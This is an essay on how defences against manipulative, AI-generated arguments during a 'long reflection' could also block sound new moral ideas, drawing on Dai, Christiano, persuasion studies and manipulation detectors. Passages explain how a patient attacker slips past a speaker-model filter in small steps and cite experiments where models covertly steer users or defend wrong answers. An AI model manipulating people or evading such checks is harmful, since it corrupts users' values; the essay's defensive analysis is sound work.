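# How defences against manipulative arguments can block sound new ideas

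## Why a society in long reflection would screen arguments

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out its values before it takes irreversible steps. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have done the most to promote it. They argue that thoughtful people in past centuries defended slavery and much else that now looks monstrous, and that the present generation has no good reason to think it is the first to get everything right. Later generations can correct most moral mistakes, but they may not be able to correct one that a civilisation has carried to other stars or built into machines more powerful than itself.

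A society that planned to spend centuries deciding what to value would be exposed to arguments that persuade people without being sound. It would want some protection from them, but the same protection could block the sound new arguments it hoped to find.

### What the long reflection is for, and what it postpones

In an interview quoted at length in the critical essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, with extinction risk close to zero and far more intelligence at their disposal than anyone has now. He reasons that 10,000 years is almost nothing compared with a future of billions of years. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he asks for "many centuries" before humanity spreads across the stars. Ord named no length at first. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice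 and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), he outlined a strategy in which humanity would secure itself against catastrophe, then reflect for "as long as it needs to be", and only then build the future it had settled on. Later, in the discussion beneath *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a July 2026 essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, he said the reflection should ideally last thousands of years, and at most millions, because a longer delay would lose an appreciable share of the future.

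Ord wants to delay only radical technologies and choices, such as artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) or the settlement of the galaxy, until people know that the risk is low, that they cannot avoid it, or how to make a safer version. Ordinary invention would continue. He complains that the economist Robin Hanson attacks a straw man, a ban on everything new until the thinking is over. Hanson's objection, at least as *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts it, is stronger than that. He argues that small local changes add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would take something like a world government. People who grew up under that government might come to like a static world and never end the pause. Ord avoids part of this problem by postponing only a short list of choices, but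 someone would still have to enforce the delay for a very long time, even when presented with a brilliant argument for going ahead.

MacAskill and Ord both want good arguments to decide the outcome of the long reflection. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a wider idea, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future. Among the possible conditions for such a society, he lists collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord called current political discourse very poor and asked for conclusions that people in a thousand years would still accept. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill* episode, MacAskill said that if the long reflection took place on Twitter, it might be better not to bother, but he also said that a society with a fixed canon of values that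 nobody could question would be very bad. Protections for the long reflection therefore have to guard against poor discourse without putting a fixed set of values beyond question.

### How an argument could do the damage

Security against asteroids and engineered plagues does not protect a society from bad ideas. Dai's essay lists human flaws that he thinks people must fix before they build extremely powerful technologies. One is that people are easily manipulated by flattery, hero worship or plausible-sounding philosophy. His examples of such philosophy are Objectivism, Ayn Rand's doctrine of rational self-interest, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. He fears that a reflecting society could drift into the wrong values and find no way out, or stop reflecting early because everybody had become too sure of the answer. Either would be lock-in, a state in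 which values, beliefs or institutions can no longer change in practice.

Ord is less worried. He expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them, and he points to three thousand years of moral progress that nobody organised. That history is some evidence, but it covers only human persuaders working at human speed. The argument is also somewhat circular, since people now judge the result to be progress by the values that won.

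AI weakens the comparison with the past. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argued that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard, and he listed five ways AI development might still end well, including the long reflection. In another, AI systems stay obedient to their users, and enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually. Dai wrote in the discussion of the essay that the route through obedient AI needs a solution to AI corrupting human values, whether intentionally or not. The long reflection needs one too if AI systems take part in it. MacAskill and Ord both expect machines to help, though Ord would use only tools that are narrower and safer than superintelligence.

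In intentional corruption, a person or system that stands to gain from a shift in other people's values uses an AI to shift them. Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job. The attacker's AI can check whether the target now accepts the desired belief or has started to behave in the desired way, so it can learn by trial and error. A defending AI would have to learn the difference between manipulation and useful discussion, and nobody knows how to score its attempts. Cutting off all contact with outsiders would work, but it would also stop the moral learning that the defence is meant to protect.

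Arguments can corrupt someone's values without anyone intending it. Imagine an honest assistant that helps someone work out what is right. It produces arguments, observes which of them convince the user, and produces more like those. Suppose the user falls for only one bad argument in a thousand. If the assistant tries 5,000 bad arguments, each with the same independent chance of convincing the user, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 percent. An error rate that would be excellent in ordinary life gives almost no protection against a search of that size. Moral philosophy also has no equivalent of the proof checker that could reject bad arguments in mathematics, so the user may be left with a conviction based on a bad argument that the assistant found by accident and that neither of them has any reason to doubt.

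One participant in the discussion of Dai's 2019 essay was more hopeful. They argued that people who care about philosophy already worry about value drift, meaning gradual change in what they value, so they would tell their AI systems to be careful, and systems that followed their wishes would be. The participant saw deliberate corruption as a problem of incentives, which policy might change. Dai replied that competition pushes AI providers to give users whatever they ask for, and that a cautious system, when unsure, has to ask its user questions, which may themselves corrupt the user. The second reply is harder to answer, because caution helps only if the system can recognise a corrupting question, and it is unclear whether it can.

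Two studies from 2025 measured how persuasive AI systems are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain converse with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the comparisons that were not ties.

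Both experiments used short conversations about matters such as public policy, and these shifted opinions somewhat. No one has shown that a machine can persuade a population to abandon its deepest values. But newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found fits Dai's argument that optimising for persuasion may come at the expense of truth. Persuasion can also correct false beliefs, as when conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. So a society could not protect itself by treating every effective persuader as a threat.

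### Filters and their two kinds of error

From here on, "filter" means any person, rule, institution or AI system that blocks, delays or labels arguments before people act on them. Examples include a journal editor, a constitutional rule that makes a parliament vote twice, a year apart, and software that attaches a warning to a message. The term covers much more than censorship, and a filter that only delays or labels arguments can still determine which ideas people consider.

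An adversarial argument is one that a person or search process has chosen because it will persuade its audience of a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. Every statement in it can be true, as when a lobbyist reads forty studies and cites only the three that suit the client. Dai's honest assistant also produces adversarial arguments, unintentionally, whenever it chooses arguments only for how convincing they are.

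A sound argument is one that ought to change its audience's mind. (Logicians use the word more narrowly, for a valid argument with true premises.) People disagree about the standard for this "ought", as the discussion beneath *The Long (Self-)Correction* illustrates. A participant compares reflection to factoring an enormous number. A stranger might supply a divisor that the searcher would never have found alone, and a hypnotist might convince the searcher that the answer is 2 × 2. A good process of reflection has to accept the stranger's help and resist the hypnotist. The reply was that a number has the same factors no matter how anyone looks for them, while on some views of ethics there is no right answer beyond whatever a good process of reflection arrives at. People who hold such a view must judge soundness by idealised deliberation, the process of thought and discussion whose conclusions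 people would endorse if it went well. They can still object to the hypnotist, but only by explaining what is wrong with hypnosis as a way of deliberating, because they have no independent answer to compare with 2 × 2.

A transformative idea is a sound idea that overturns basic beliefs or values, including some of the standards people use to judge ideas. One example is the claim that a ruler needs the consent of the ruled. It failed by the standards of people who judged political claims by scripture and royal descent, and part of its point was that those standards were wrong.

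A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a sound argument that the filter treats as an attack and blocks. "Positive" here means only that the filter flagged the argument as an attack. A spam filter makes this error when it sends a genuine job offer to the junk folder, where the applicant never looks. A false negative is a manipulative or badly mistaken argument that the filter lets through. For example, a caller posing as a bank's fraud department persuades a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account, and the bank's security check approves the payment.

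The bank's customer will at least find out about the mistake, while the job applicant may never learn that there was an offer. A society that wants to keep its options open has to care about whether mistakes get noticed as well as how often each kind happens.

### What a manipulative argument and a transformative idea have in common

The simplest filter would block any argument that moves people too far from their current values. Someone in the discussion of Dai's 2026 essay proposed a version of this, in which humanity would commit now to its values as of 2026. They reasoned that if almost everyone later adopted values that people of 2026 would hate, the most likely explanation would be that an all-consuming ideology had taken over society. But they also recognised that past civilisations with the same rule would probably have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives.

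A conscientious guardian of public opinion in ancient Athens would have seen the same features in an argument against slavery as in a destructive cult's recruiting pitch. The argument contradicted what nearly everyone believed, and would soon have contradicted Aristotle, who took moral questions as seriously as anyone alive and still defended slavery. It threatened the city's economy, gave citizens reason to distrust their fathers and teachers, and relied partly on their pity. A plea for slightly milder treatment of slaves would have met much less resistance because it would have changed so little. Manipulative arguments and transformative ideas both push people far from their current beliefs, and an alarmed guardian notices that distance first.

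A society could screen arguments by their methods of persuasion and ignore how far they move people. *What We Owe the Future* comes close to this approach, since MacAskill would discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, above all among people in power. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that such a list catches too little. A bad system of ideas does not need liars if its followers avoid any research that might bring them social punishment, or rerun an analysis until it gives the result they already know to be correct. The essay also argues that a long reflection would make matters worse, because war, commerce and growth punish people who misunderstand the world, and without that discipline ideas could spread mainly by being fun to believe or by stigmatising unbelievers. This seems to overrate war and commerce, which have also rewarded plenty of useful falsehoods,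 but the objection to the list still holds. A dishonest movement could obey a rule against lying, and broadening the rule to cover social pressure and wishful analysis would also catch many sincere reformers.

A better filter would have to recognise good reasoning. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suspects that defence against AI persuasion may require a solution to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. Judging by comparable fields, he thinks this may take several decades at least. A society in long reflection would have that much time, but it would hear arguments throughout and would have to screen them with whatever filters it had at that point.

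## How a filter might tell manipulation from honest argument

In 2021 Dai had a long online exchange with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano had described a future in which automated systems look at most messages before he does and identify what effect the sender wants. Dai could not see how these systems would tell manipulation from an ordinary conversation about right and wrong. An attacker could tell an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until he adopted some ideology and started to spread it, while avoiding anything his systems would flag.

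In an invented case, a society in long reflection has pledged not to settle other stars for a thousand years. Ines, a philosopher, writes to her old friend Tomas that the person living in his body forty years from now will share few of his beliefs or memories. She argues that Tomas may not sign away a stranger's freedom, so he may not sign away that person's either, and that no promise binds anyone for more than about ten years. She adds a picture of an old man still working off a contract he signed at twenty.

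Ines's message contains no false statement of fact. If she is right, the pledge no longer binds anyone who made it more than ten years ago, and many marriages and mortgages are no longer binding either. Someone impatient to launch the ships would want Tomas to believe this. But Ines may simply have changed her mind after thinking about personal identity for twenty years.

### Modelling the speaker

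Dai guessed at how a filter might work. Tomas's filter would keep a statistical model of what an uncompromised Ines might say, based on everything she has written and said to him. For each new message, the model would estimate the probability that she would have produced something like it on her own. A very low probability would count as evidence that an AI-powered attack has captured Ines and is now using her to reach her friends.

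Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what happens next:

odds of capture after the message = odds before × (chance that a captured Ines sends it ÷ chance that an uncompromised Ines sends it)

Suppose the filter starts with a 1 percent probability that someone has captured Ines. It assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to her sending a message like this if she has been captured, and 1 in 10,000 if she hasn't. The ratio is 100, so the odds of capture go from 1:99 to 100:99, which is slightly more likely than not. Had she written only that very old contracts deserve a review, the filter might have put the chance of her writing it unprompted at 1 in 200. With the other probability unchanged, the ratio would be 2, and the probability of capture would rise to about 2 percent.

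The filter reacts to how surprising the message is coming from Ines, without testing whether promises lapse. An honest change of mind on a basic question is about as surprising as anything a person can say.

Dai saw that the model would have to allow for people changing their minds through their own thinking and through talking to others. To do that properly, the filter would need to know which new conclusions Ines might honestly reach. It would have to work through the philosophy itself to predict from her earlier books that she would conclude that promises lapse. Otherwise it could only extrapolate from how people have changed their minds before. Dai imagined Ines's own assistant warning her that the message would make Tomas's filter more suspicious and asking whether she still wanted to send it. He feared that filters would come to steer moral progress in this way.

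A patient attacker can get past such a filter more easily than an honest Ines can. If someone has captured her, the attacker can move in small steps, each of which an uncompromised Ines would have been just as likely to take. Every ratio is then close to 1, so the odds of capture hardly change. The honest Ines has no reason to plan her messages around a filter, so she sends the whole argument at once and the filter flags it.

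Current systems already misread legitimate relationships. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested language models as guards against social engineering, in which a con artist gets people to trust the wrong person, and included legitimate conversations as a check. In a test without live interaction, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o wrongly found a failure of trust in 52 and 60 of the legitimate cases, although they generally did not step in. Llama3.1-8B, a small model tested live, made the same kind of mistake without acting on it in 34 legitimate cases and acted on it in another 19. These models are old or small, and newer ones may well do better. Still, even mistakes that lead to no intervention would matter in a filter that keeps a running score, because Ines's next message would start from a higher suspicion than 1 percent without her or Tomas being warned about anything.

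### Judging the message's effect

Christiano told Dai that he had a different approach in mind. He thought it better to look directly at what a message will do to its reader than to guess whether the sender is malicious or captured. Such a filter uses the message and a model of Tomas to predict what he will believe or do after reading, and judges whether he would regard the change as an error. It makes little use of Ines's history, so it doesn't penalise her for surprising the people who know her.

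He was optimistic because he believed that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. He thought this was clearest when an attacker generates many messages and sends the one that looks most likely to manipulate the target. To choose it, the attacker must predict how the target will respond to each message. A defender with equal skill can make the same prediction about the message that arrives, and so recognise the danger.

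Dai asked for an example of a sentence such a filter might produce. Christiano replied that it would depend on the attack. If the message leads Tomas to a false inference, the filter should explain the mistake. If it threatens him, the filter should help him follow his preferred policy on threats. The prototype in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives some idea of the first kind of help. It highlights the suspect wording in a chatbot's reply, names the tactic, and describes a possible hidden incentive behind it.

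However, identifying manipulative tactics is different from predicting their effects. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked an AI assistant for everyday advice. In some conversations, the assistant was secretly steering them towards one of its operator's goals. The researchers then ran four existing detection frameworks on the transcripts. Only one of the nine resulting scores correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

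Language models that read a conversation and predicted the shift directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their typical error was still 20 points or more on a 100-point scale. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so this was not much better than predicting the average shift for everyone. The models did worst when a personalised assistant had a benign goal, so legitimate influence was, if anything, harder to predict.

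These results do not refute the parity claim, because an attacker with the same models would know just as little about any one target. But the attacker can use trial and error, sending messages to ten thousand people and keeping the ones that work, while Tomas's filter has to classify each message the first time it arrives.

Even if a filter could perfectly predict that Ines's message will turn Tomas from a firm believer in old promises into a doubter, it would still have the harder task of judging whether that change is an error. Dai asked how an AI could compute the extent to which a message leads someone away from idealised deliberation, and Christiano answered with a simple case.

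Let X be the judgement that Tomas would reach after idealised deliberation about how strongly a forty-year-old promise binds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody can run that deliberation, but Tomas's AI can observe X′, the judgement he actually reaches after ordinary thought and conversation. The AI then acts on X″, its best guess at X. An attacker who wants to change what the AI does sends Tomas a message that distorts X′, hoping that this will also distort X″.

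Christiano shows that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot push X″ in any direction that the attacker can predict. Before the message arrives, the AI's best guess is the expected value of X given what it knows. The attacker chose the message using only information that the AI also has, so the choice gives the AI no new information about X. Tomas's verdict may give it some, but if the AI's best guess is coherent, it cannot expect to revise that guess in a known direction, because it would already have made the revision.

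Suppose the AI's best guess is 70, and both sides know that the message lowers people's verdicts by about 30 points whether or not promises really lapse. Tomas reads it and reports 40. The AI expected 40 from someone for whom the right answer is 70, so X″ stays at 70. If he had reported 55, the AI would have raised its guess, because the message lowered his verdict less than expected. Christiano added that if a message predictably moves Tomas's verdict, the AI also knows that the verdict has become less informative about X. In practice, the AI will not know the exact size of the effect, so it cannot simply add the 30 points back.

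This is a real defence, but it protects only the AI's decisions, and Tomas remains convinced that old promises mean nothing. It also assumes that the sender has nothing to teach. If Ines is honest and has twenty years of thought behind her, she may know something the AI does not, and X″ should then change. Even when the two have exactly the same facts, the proof assumes that the AI has already worked out everything that follows from them, whereas a philosophical argument is often valuable because nobody had worked it out before.

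Christiano listed complications of his own. The idealised process that produces X has no definition. Deferring to Tomas is different from treating his opinion as evidence, so it is unclear what an AI that defers to him should do when Tomas, at 40, orders it to stop acting on 70. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and the attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

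The last of these leads to the limit he conceded. Suppose that on an ordinary day Ines might write any of ten messages about promises, some of which would move Tomas towards her conclusion and some away from it. An attacker drafts all ten, sends the one that would move him most towards it, and does the same the next week. Ines could have written every message sent, but over time the selection moves Tomas further towards her conclusion than her ordinary messages would.

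Suppose honest messages have an average pull of zero, and measure the pull in standard deviations. If each message Tomas receives is the strongest of ten drafts, it pulls by about 1.54 on average, so twenty messages move him about 31 units. Twenty honest messages would typically leave him four or five units from where he started, in either direction. A defender who knows that the honest average is zero will notice the pattern long before the twentieth message. Christiano relied on the defender being unable to tell chance from manipulation at first, but seeing after a few instances that the errors keep pointing the same way.

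But if promises really do lapse, careful people who think about the question will tend to agree with Ines, and their honest messages may have an average pull of 1.5 rather than zero, even with no attacker. The defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but not whether the messages are surprisingly persuasive or good reasoning simply leads to their conclusion, because only the attacker has seen the nine discarded drafts.

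Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and you and your AI do not, or when you want to defer to a process that includes other people. That is the usual situation in a long reflection, where people talk to one another about what to value because none of them can settle it alone. He had been picturing a short, dangerous period in which people get on with their ordinary business and leave most moral questions until later. For that period, he suggested telling one's AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. That seems sensible for a few years, but over a whole long reflection it would do as much harm as cutting off all contact with outsiders. Christiano did not think the problem particularly hard in principle, but he thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

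### Training on questions with known answers

Perhaps a machine can learn to recognise manipulation from examples, even if nobody can define it. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes a way to produce those examples. One AI system, the persuader, practises convincing people of statements that the experimenters know to be true or false. An analyser studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms that people can check. A more limited system, the detector, learns to recognise those techniques. The persuader then has to convince people who have the detector's help, which pushes it to invent new techniques. The cycle repeats until the persuader stops finding new ones.

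The filter relies on a distinction between symmetric and asymmetric techniques. A symmetric technique works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, as flattery presumably does. An asymmetric technique, such as a deduction that the listener can check line by line, works much better for truths. The filter lists the techniques in a message, perhaps noting that people arguing for false conclusions use a certain one three times as often as people arguing for true ones. It does this without judging the speaker or predicting what the listener will end up believing.

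Methods of this general kind can work well on questions with an answer key. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) had one AI model defend deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions to a smaller model that did not know about the deception. The smaller model rejected 94 percent of the wrong answers. It still rejected 91 percent when the deceiver was told that its judge was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The study tried only two deceptive strategies, so a more inventive deceiver might do better.

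*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) goes further and trains the judge against a "sneaky" opponent that tries to make wrong answers convincing. The researchers give this opponent the correct answer so that it can avoid it, but they would have no correct answer to give it for Ines's question.

A detector also needs examples of sound persuasion, or it will learn to reject sound arguments too. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) tested language models on trivia questions. In half the cases another speaker tried to talk the model out of a correct answer, and in the other half the speaker tried to talk it into one. The largest model originally accepted correct answers 61.5 percent of the time. After training only to resist persuasion, it accepted them 13.7 percent of the time and was no better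 than before at keeping its own correct answers in this test. Training on both kinds of case raised acceptance to 68.7 percent, and the model kept its own correct answers 80.4 percent of the time, up from 54.5 percent. So a filter can become harder to fool without rejecting more sound arguments, provided that someone can say which answers are right.

They also found that two numbers predicted almost perfectly whether a model trained in this balanced way would change its answer: the probability it already gave to its own answer and the probability it already gave to the alternative. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. This works well for trivia, because answers that a well-read model rates as probable are usually true, but it works very badly for transformative ideas. Nearly everything written about promises makes Ines's conclusion look implausible, so a model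 trained on that writing would presumably reject it.

Ines's message is also hard for a detector to judge because a fact-checker would find nothing to catch in it, or in an attacker's version of it. On factual questions, deception usually includes something that can be checked. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so a fact-checker would have had something to catch in nearly every conversation that misled anyone.

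That leaves the style of Ines's argument, which does look manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists cues that include appeals to guilt and attempts to make people doubt their own perception, such as by questioning what they remember. Ines's old man with his contract could count as an appeal to guilt. Her claim about how little of his memory Tomas will keep could count as an attempt to make him doubt his perception, though anyone discussing personal identity has to say something similar. To find out whether such moves are symmetric in moral philosophy, a researcher would need a set of moral arguments already sorted by whether their conclusions are right.

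Dai objected to the proposal because philosophy has no list of statements that people are very sure are true or false. He added that some forms of deception might be peculiar to philosophy, and that no amount of training on other subjects would uncover them. Using moral questions that almost everyone regards as settled to get round this would train the detector to treat arguments as good when they lead to what almost everyone now believes, even where that consensus is wrong.

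The proposal also lists weaknesses that aren't philosophical. Some techniques may be beyond human understanding, and a detector that examines what a message contains will miss manipulation by omission, as when an adviser never says anything good about a group it wants to undermine. The research could also do harm if somebody leaked a powerful technique before defences were in place. One reader compared the project to making viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and could hardly think of anyone they would trust with the results.

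Another participant thought that Dai's objection counted in the plan's favour. Where people get no feedback, the default is to teach AI systems to imitate human reasoning, mistakes included. One of the few ways to do better is to find habits of thought that work on questions with checkable answers and apply them to questions without such answers. The participant said this was arguably how humans became able to think about philosophy at all. Dai agreed that it could help, but thought that philosophical reasoning might partly involve a different kind of thinking that this approach would miss.

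In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version of this idea from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting that people can check, then ask the best performers the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60 percent odds that it is possible in principle to build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, but concedes that this plan could fail if morality depends on having the right intuitions to begin with. In that case, the system that forecasts best could still give the wrong answer about whether Ines is right about the old man.

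A more modest suggestion appeared in the comments on Dai's essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Researchers could build successively better models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with human reasoning that the models had not seen, and gain confidence in the models as they came to agree with that reasoning and with one another. Dai replied that the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for because nobody had yet realised they existed. If Ines's question is one of those problems, the models could all agree with each other and with Tomas and still be wrong.

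A trained detector could still be useful to a society in long reflection. Much of the manipulation the society faces will probably be ordinary, such as invented facts and false deadlines, and a good detector could remove a lot of it. But the detector would be least reliable on the messages that the society most needs to judge correctly.

### When a block counts as a mistake

Suppose Tomas's filter blocks the message. Whether this is a false positive depends on what makes an argument sound. People who disagree about that can disagree about how accurate the filter is, even when they agree on exactly what it did.

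Some philosophers think there is a truth about how long promises bind, whatever anyone would conclude after reflection. On that view, the filter erred if Ines's argument gives good reasons for a true conclusion. A true conclusion isn't quite enough on its own, because an attacker might send Tomas a terrible argument that happens to reach one, and the next terrible argument could then change his mind again. Truth is the most natural standard but the least usable, because the filter would need independent access to moral truth to apply it. With that access, it could just give Tomas the answer, and the society could cut its reflection short.

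Christiano's X relies instead on endorsement after idealised deliberation, and his first complication was that nobody has defined this process. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022) describes what it might look like. A person goes on a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, where they can talk to simulated philosophers and send copies of themselves through different lives to see what they come to believe. A procedure like this is meant to reveal the person's idealised values, which are the ones they would hold if they were "perfectly wise and informed".

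Gloor doubts that it always would. People's conclusions can depend on the order in which they meet new considerations, who is with them in the retreat, and how the adviser words things. If such small differences led Tomas to adopt very different values with equal confidence on different runs, his idealised values would be under-defined, meaning that there would be no unique set of values to identify as his. They would also be under-defined if he emerged perfectly informed and still had no view.

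Under-defined values are a particular problem for Christiano's case. Suppose Tomas accepts Ines's argument in six runs out of ten and rejects it in four, with no sign that any run is defective. Then there is no single X for X″ to estimate. The AI could report the split, but it could not say that reading the message takes Tomas away from his idealised judgement, since he has two. Blocking the message would not be clearly right or wrong. But it would influence which of two acceptable people Tomas becomes, and he might reasonably object to a filter making that choice for him.

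Gloor stresses that under-definedness comes in degrees and often does no harm. Much of what Tomas believes may come out the same on every run, and the standard still works for those beliefs. Gloor also thinks that people may reasonably differ in how open they are to changing their minds. Some guard convictions they have already formed, while others try to learn as much as they can before forming any. Tomas may be glad that the filter stopped the message if he has decided that keeping his word is part of who he is, but the same block looks like a loss if he hasn't, so the filter would have to distinguish between these cases.

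The procedure is also somewhat circular. Gloor worries about "unfairly persuasive arguments", which win people over by exploiting how their minds are built. His example is a sweet so delicious that people who taste it give up all their other values to get more and feel that they have had a moral insight. A retreat that let such arguments in would not produce values worth deferring to, so whoever designs it must already be able to recognise them. But Tomas wanted to know what idealised deliberation would conclude so that he could recognise them. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists circularity, indeterminacy and passivity among the problems with letting an idealised self settle what one should value. He concludes that people must at some point choose what to value, because none of their hypothetical selves can do it for them.

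The remaining option is to judge the process rather than the conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a distinction common among experts between manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest argument so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. By this standard, the sender's identity and purpose matter a good deal. Blocking the message was a mistake if Ines wrote it openly and in good faith, even if promises do last for ever. But if an attacker used her name to hide an attempt to break up the pledge, the filter was right to block the message, even if every word was true.

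It is harder to say what makes a process fair. A popular test is whether the influence bypasses a person's reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this test does not reliably identify manipulation. People believe most of what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and ordinary testimony is hardly manipulative. Ines's picture of the old man affects Tomas partly through his feelings, but it may also show him a drawback of long promises that he had never properly considered.

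*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses an existing procedure, the deliberative poll, as its standard instead of defining fairness. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, talks in small groups and questions experts who disagree, and the organisers record how opinions change. The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to AI models, and most of them discussed policy proposals from a set of 65 taken from four such polls. On average, these conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. The match was partial, because the polls had brought people's opinions closer together and the AI conversations did not.

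Hewitt and colleagues do not claim that the AI models changed minds in the same way as the polls, and they advise against training models to match poll results. A poll also measures only what people today think after a few days of good discussion, which may differ from what they would think after a few centuries. But people can carry out this test. A society would have to let a few hundred citizens hear Ines's blocked argument, with able critics on hand, and could then count the block as a mistake if many of them were persuaded.

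## When it is reasonable to ignore an argument one cannot refute

Suppose Tomas's filter lets Ines's message through. He reads it three times and cannot find a mistake, but still thinks that old promises are binding. Several writers think he doesn't have to answer Ines or agree with her, though many people would say he must do one or the other. The writers' reasons are relevant to filters too, because blocking an argument is a way of ignoring it on someone else's behalf.

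### Giving up on judging arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how, when he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he could not believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times. The cycle ended when he read other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted one another, since Noah's flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these theories had to be false, yet all had seemed practically proven. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

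He named this policy after learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to escape because its earlier attempts failed. If you show him a good argument that historians are wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. He applies the policy only to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks less educated people should apply it much more widely, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

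Scott Alexander's best example in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" is medicine. Someone complained to him that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and also that between 50 and 90 percent of medical studies are wrong. If the second complaint is even roughly true, a doctor who changed treatments after every impressive study would harm many patients. His other example is weaker. He suggests that some engineers become terrorists partly because clever engineers have never been misled by an argument too sophisticated for them to judge, and so act on the first one they encounter.

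Alexander thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he concedes that they are also the only people who can work out that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, and make others willing to consider it. The policy preserves whatever a person's surroundings taught them. That is fine if they were taught to trust archaeologists, but he notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work is the one that sounds weird. A long reflection would depend on people who never learned the helplessness for its new ideas, so it should presumably include some of them as well as people who did.

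### How much a convincing argument proves

If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, Alexander says, then being convinced is no evidence either way, and he should stick with his prior, the probability he gave the claim beforehand. Bayes' rule, which Tomas's filter used to estimate whether someone had captured Ines, also covers this case:

odds that the claim is true after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance of finding it convincing if the claim is true ÷ chance of finding it convincing if the claim is false)

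Suppose Tomas gives Ines's claim a 1 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1:99, and that arguments for true claims of this kind convince him 90 percent of the time. If arguments for false claims also convince him 90 percent of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and his estimate should stay at 1 percent after her argument convinces him. If they convince him 30 percent of the time, the ratio is 3 and his estimate should rise to about 3 percent. If they convince him only 1 percent of the time, the ratio is 90, the odds become 90:99, and his estimate should rise to about 48 percent.

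In all three cases he has read the same message and feels equally convinced. The right response depends on how often he falls for false arguments on such questions, and he can't find that out by rereading Ines's message. He could test himself as Alexander did with cranks, by reading the best cases for several incompatible theories of promising. If each one persuades him when he reads it, he should hardly change his view in response to Ines.

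Alexander is more dogmatic than the formula requires. He says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right, but a ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 1 percent. A 1 percent chance that a society is doing something monstrous may be worth years of research.

The calculation so far ignores how the argument reached Tomas. Even if only one false argument in a hundred would convince him, an adversary with 300 to choose from has about a 95 percent chance of having at least one that does, by the same calculation as for the honest assistant's 5,000 bad arguments. If the adversary can tell which one that is, the ratio falls from 90 ÷ 1 to 90 ÷ 95, and Tomas's estimate should end up slightly below 1 percent.

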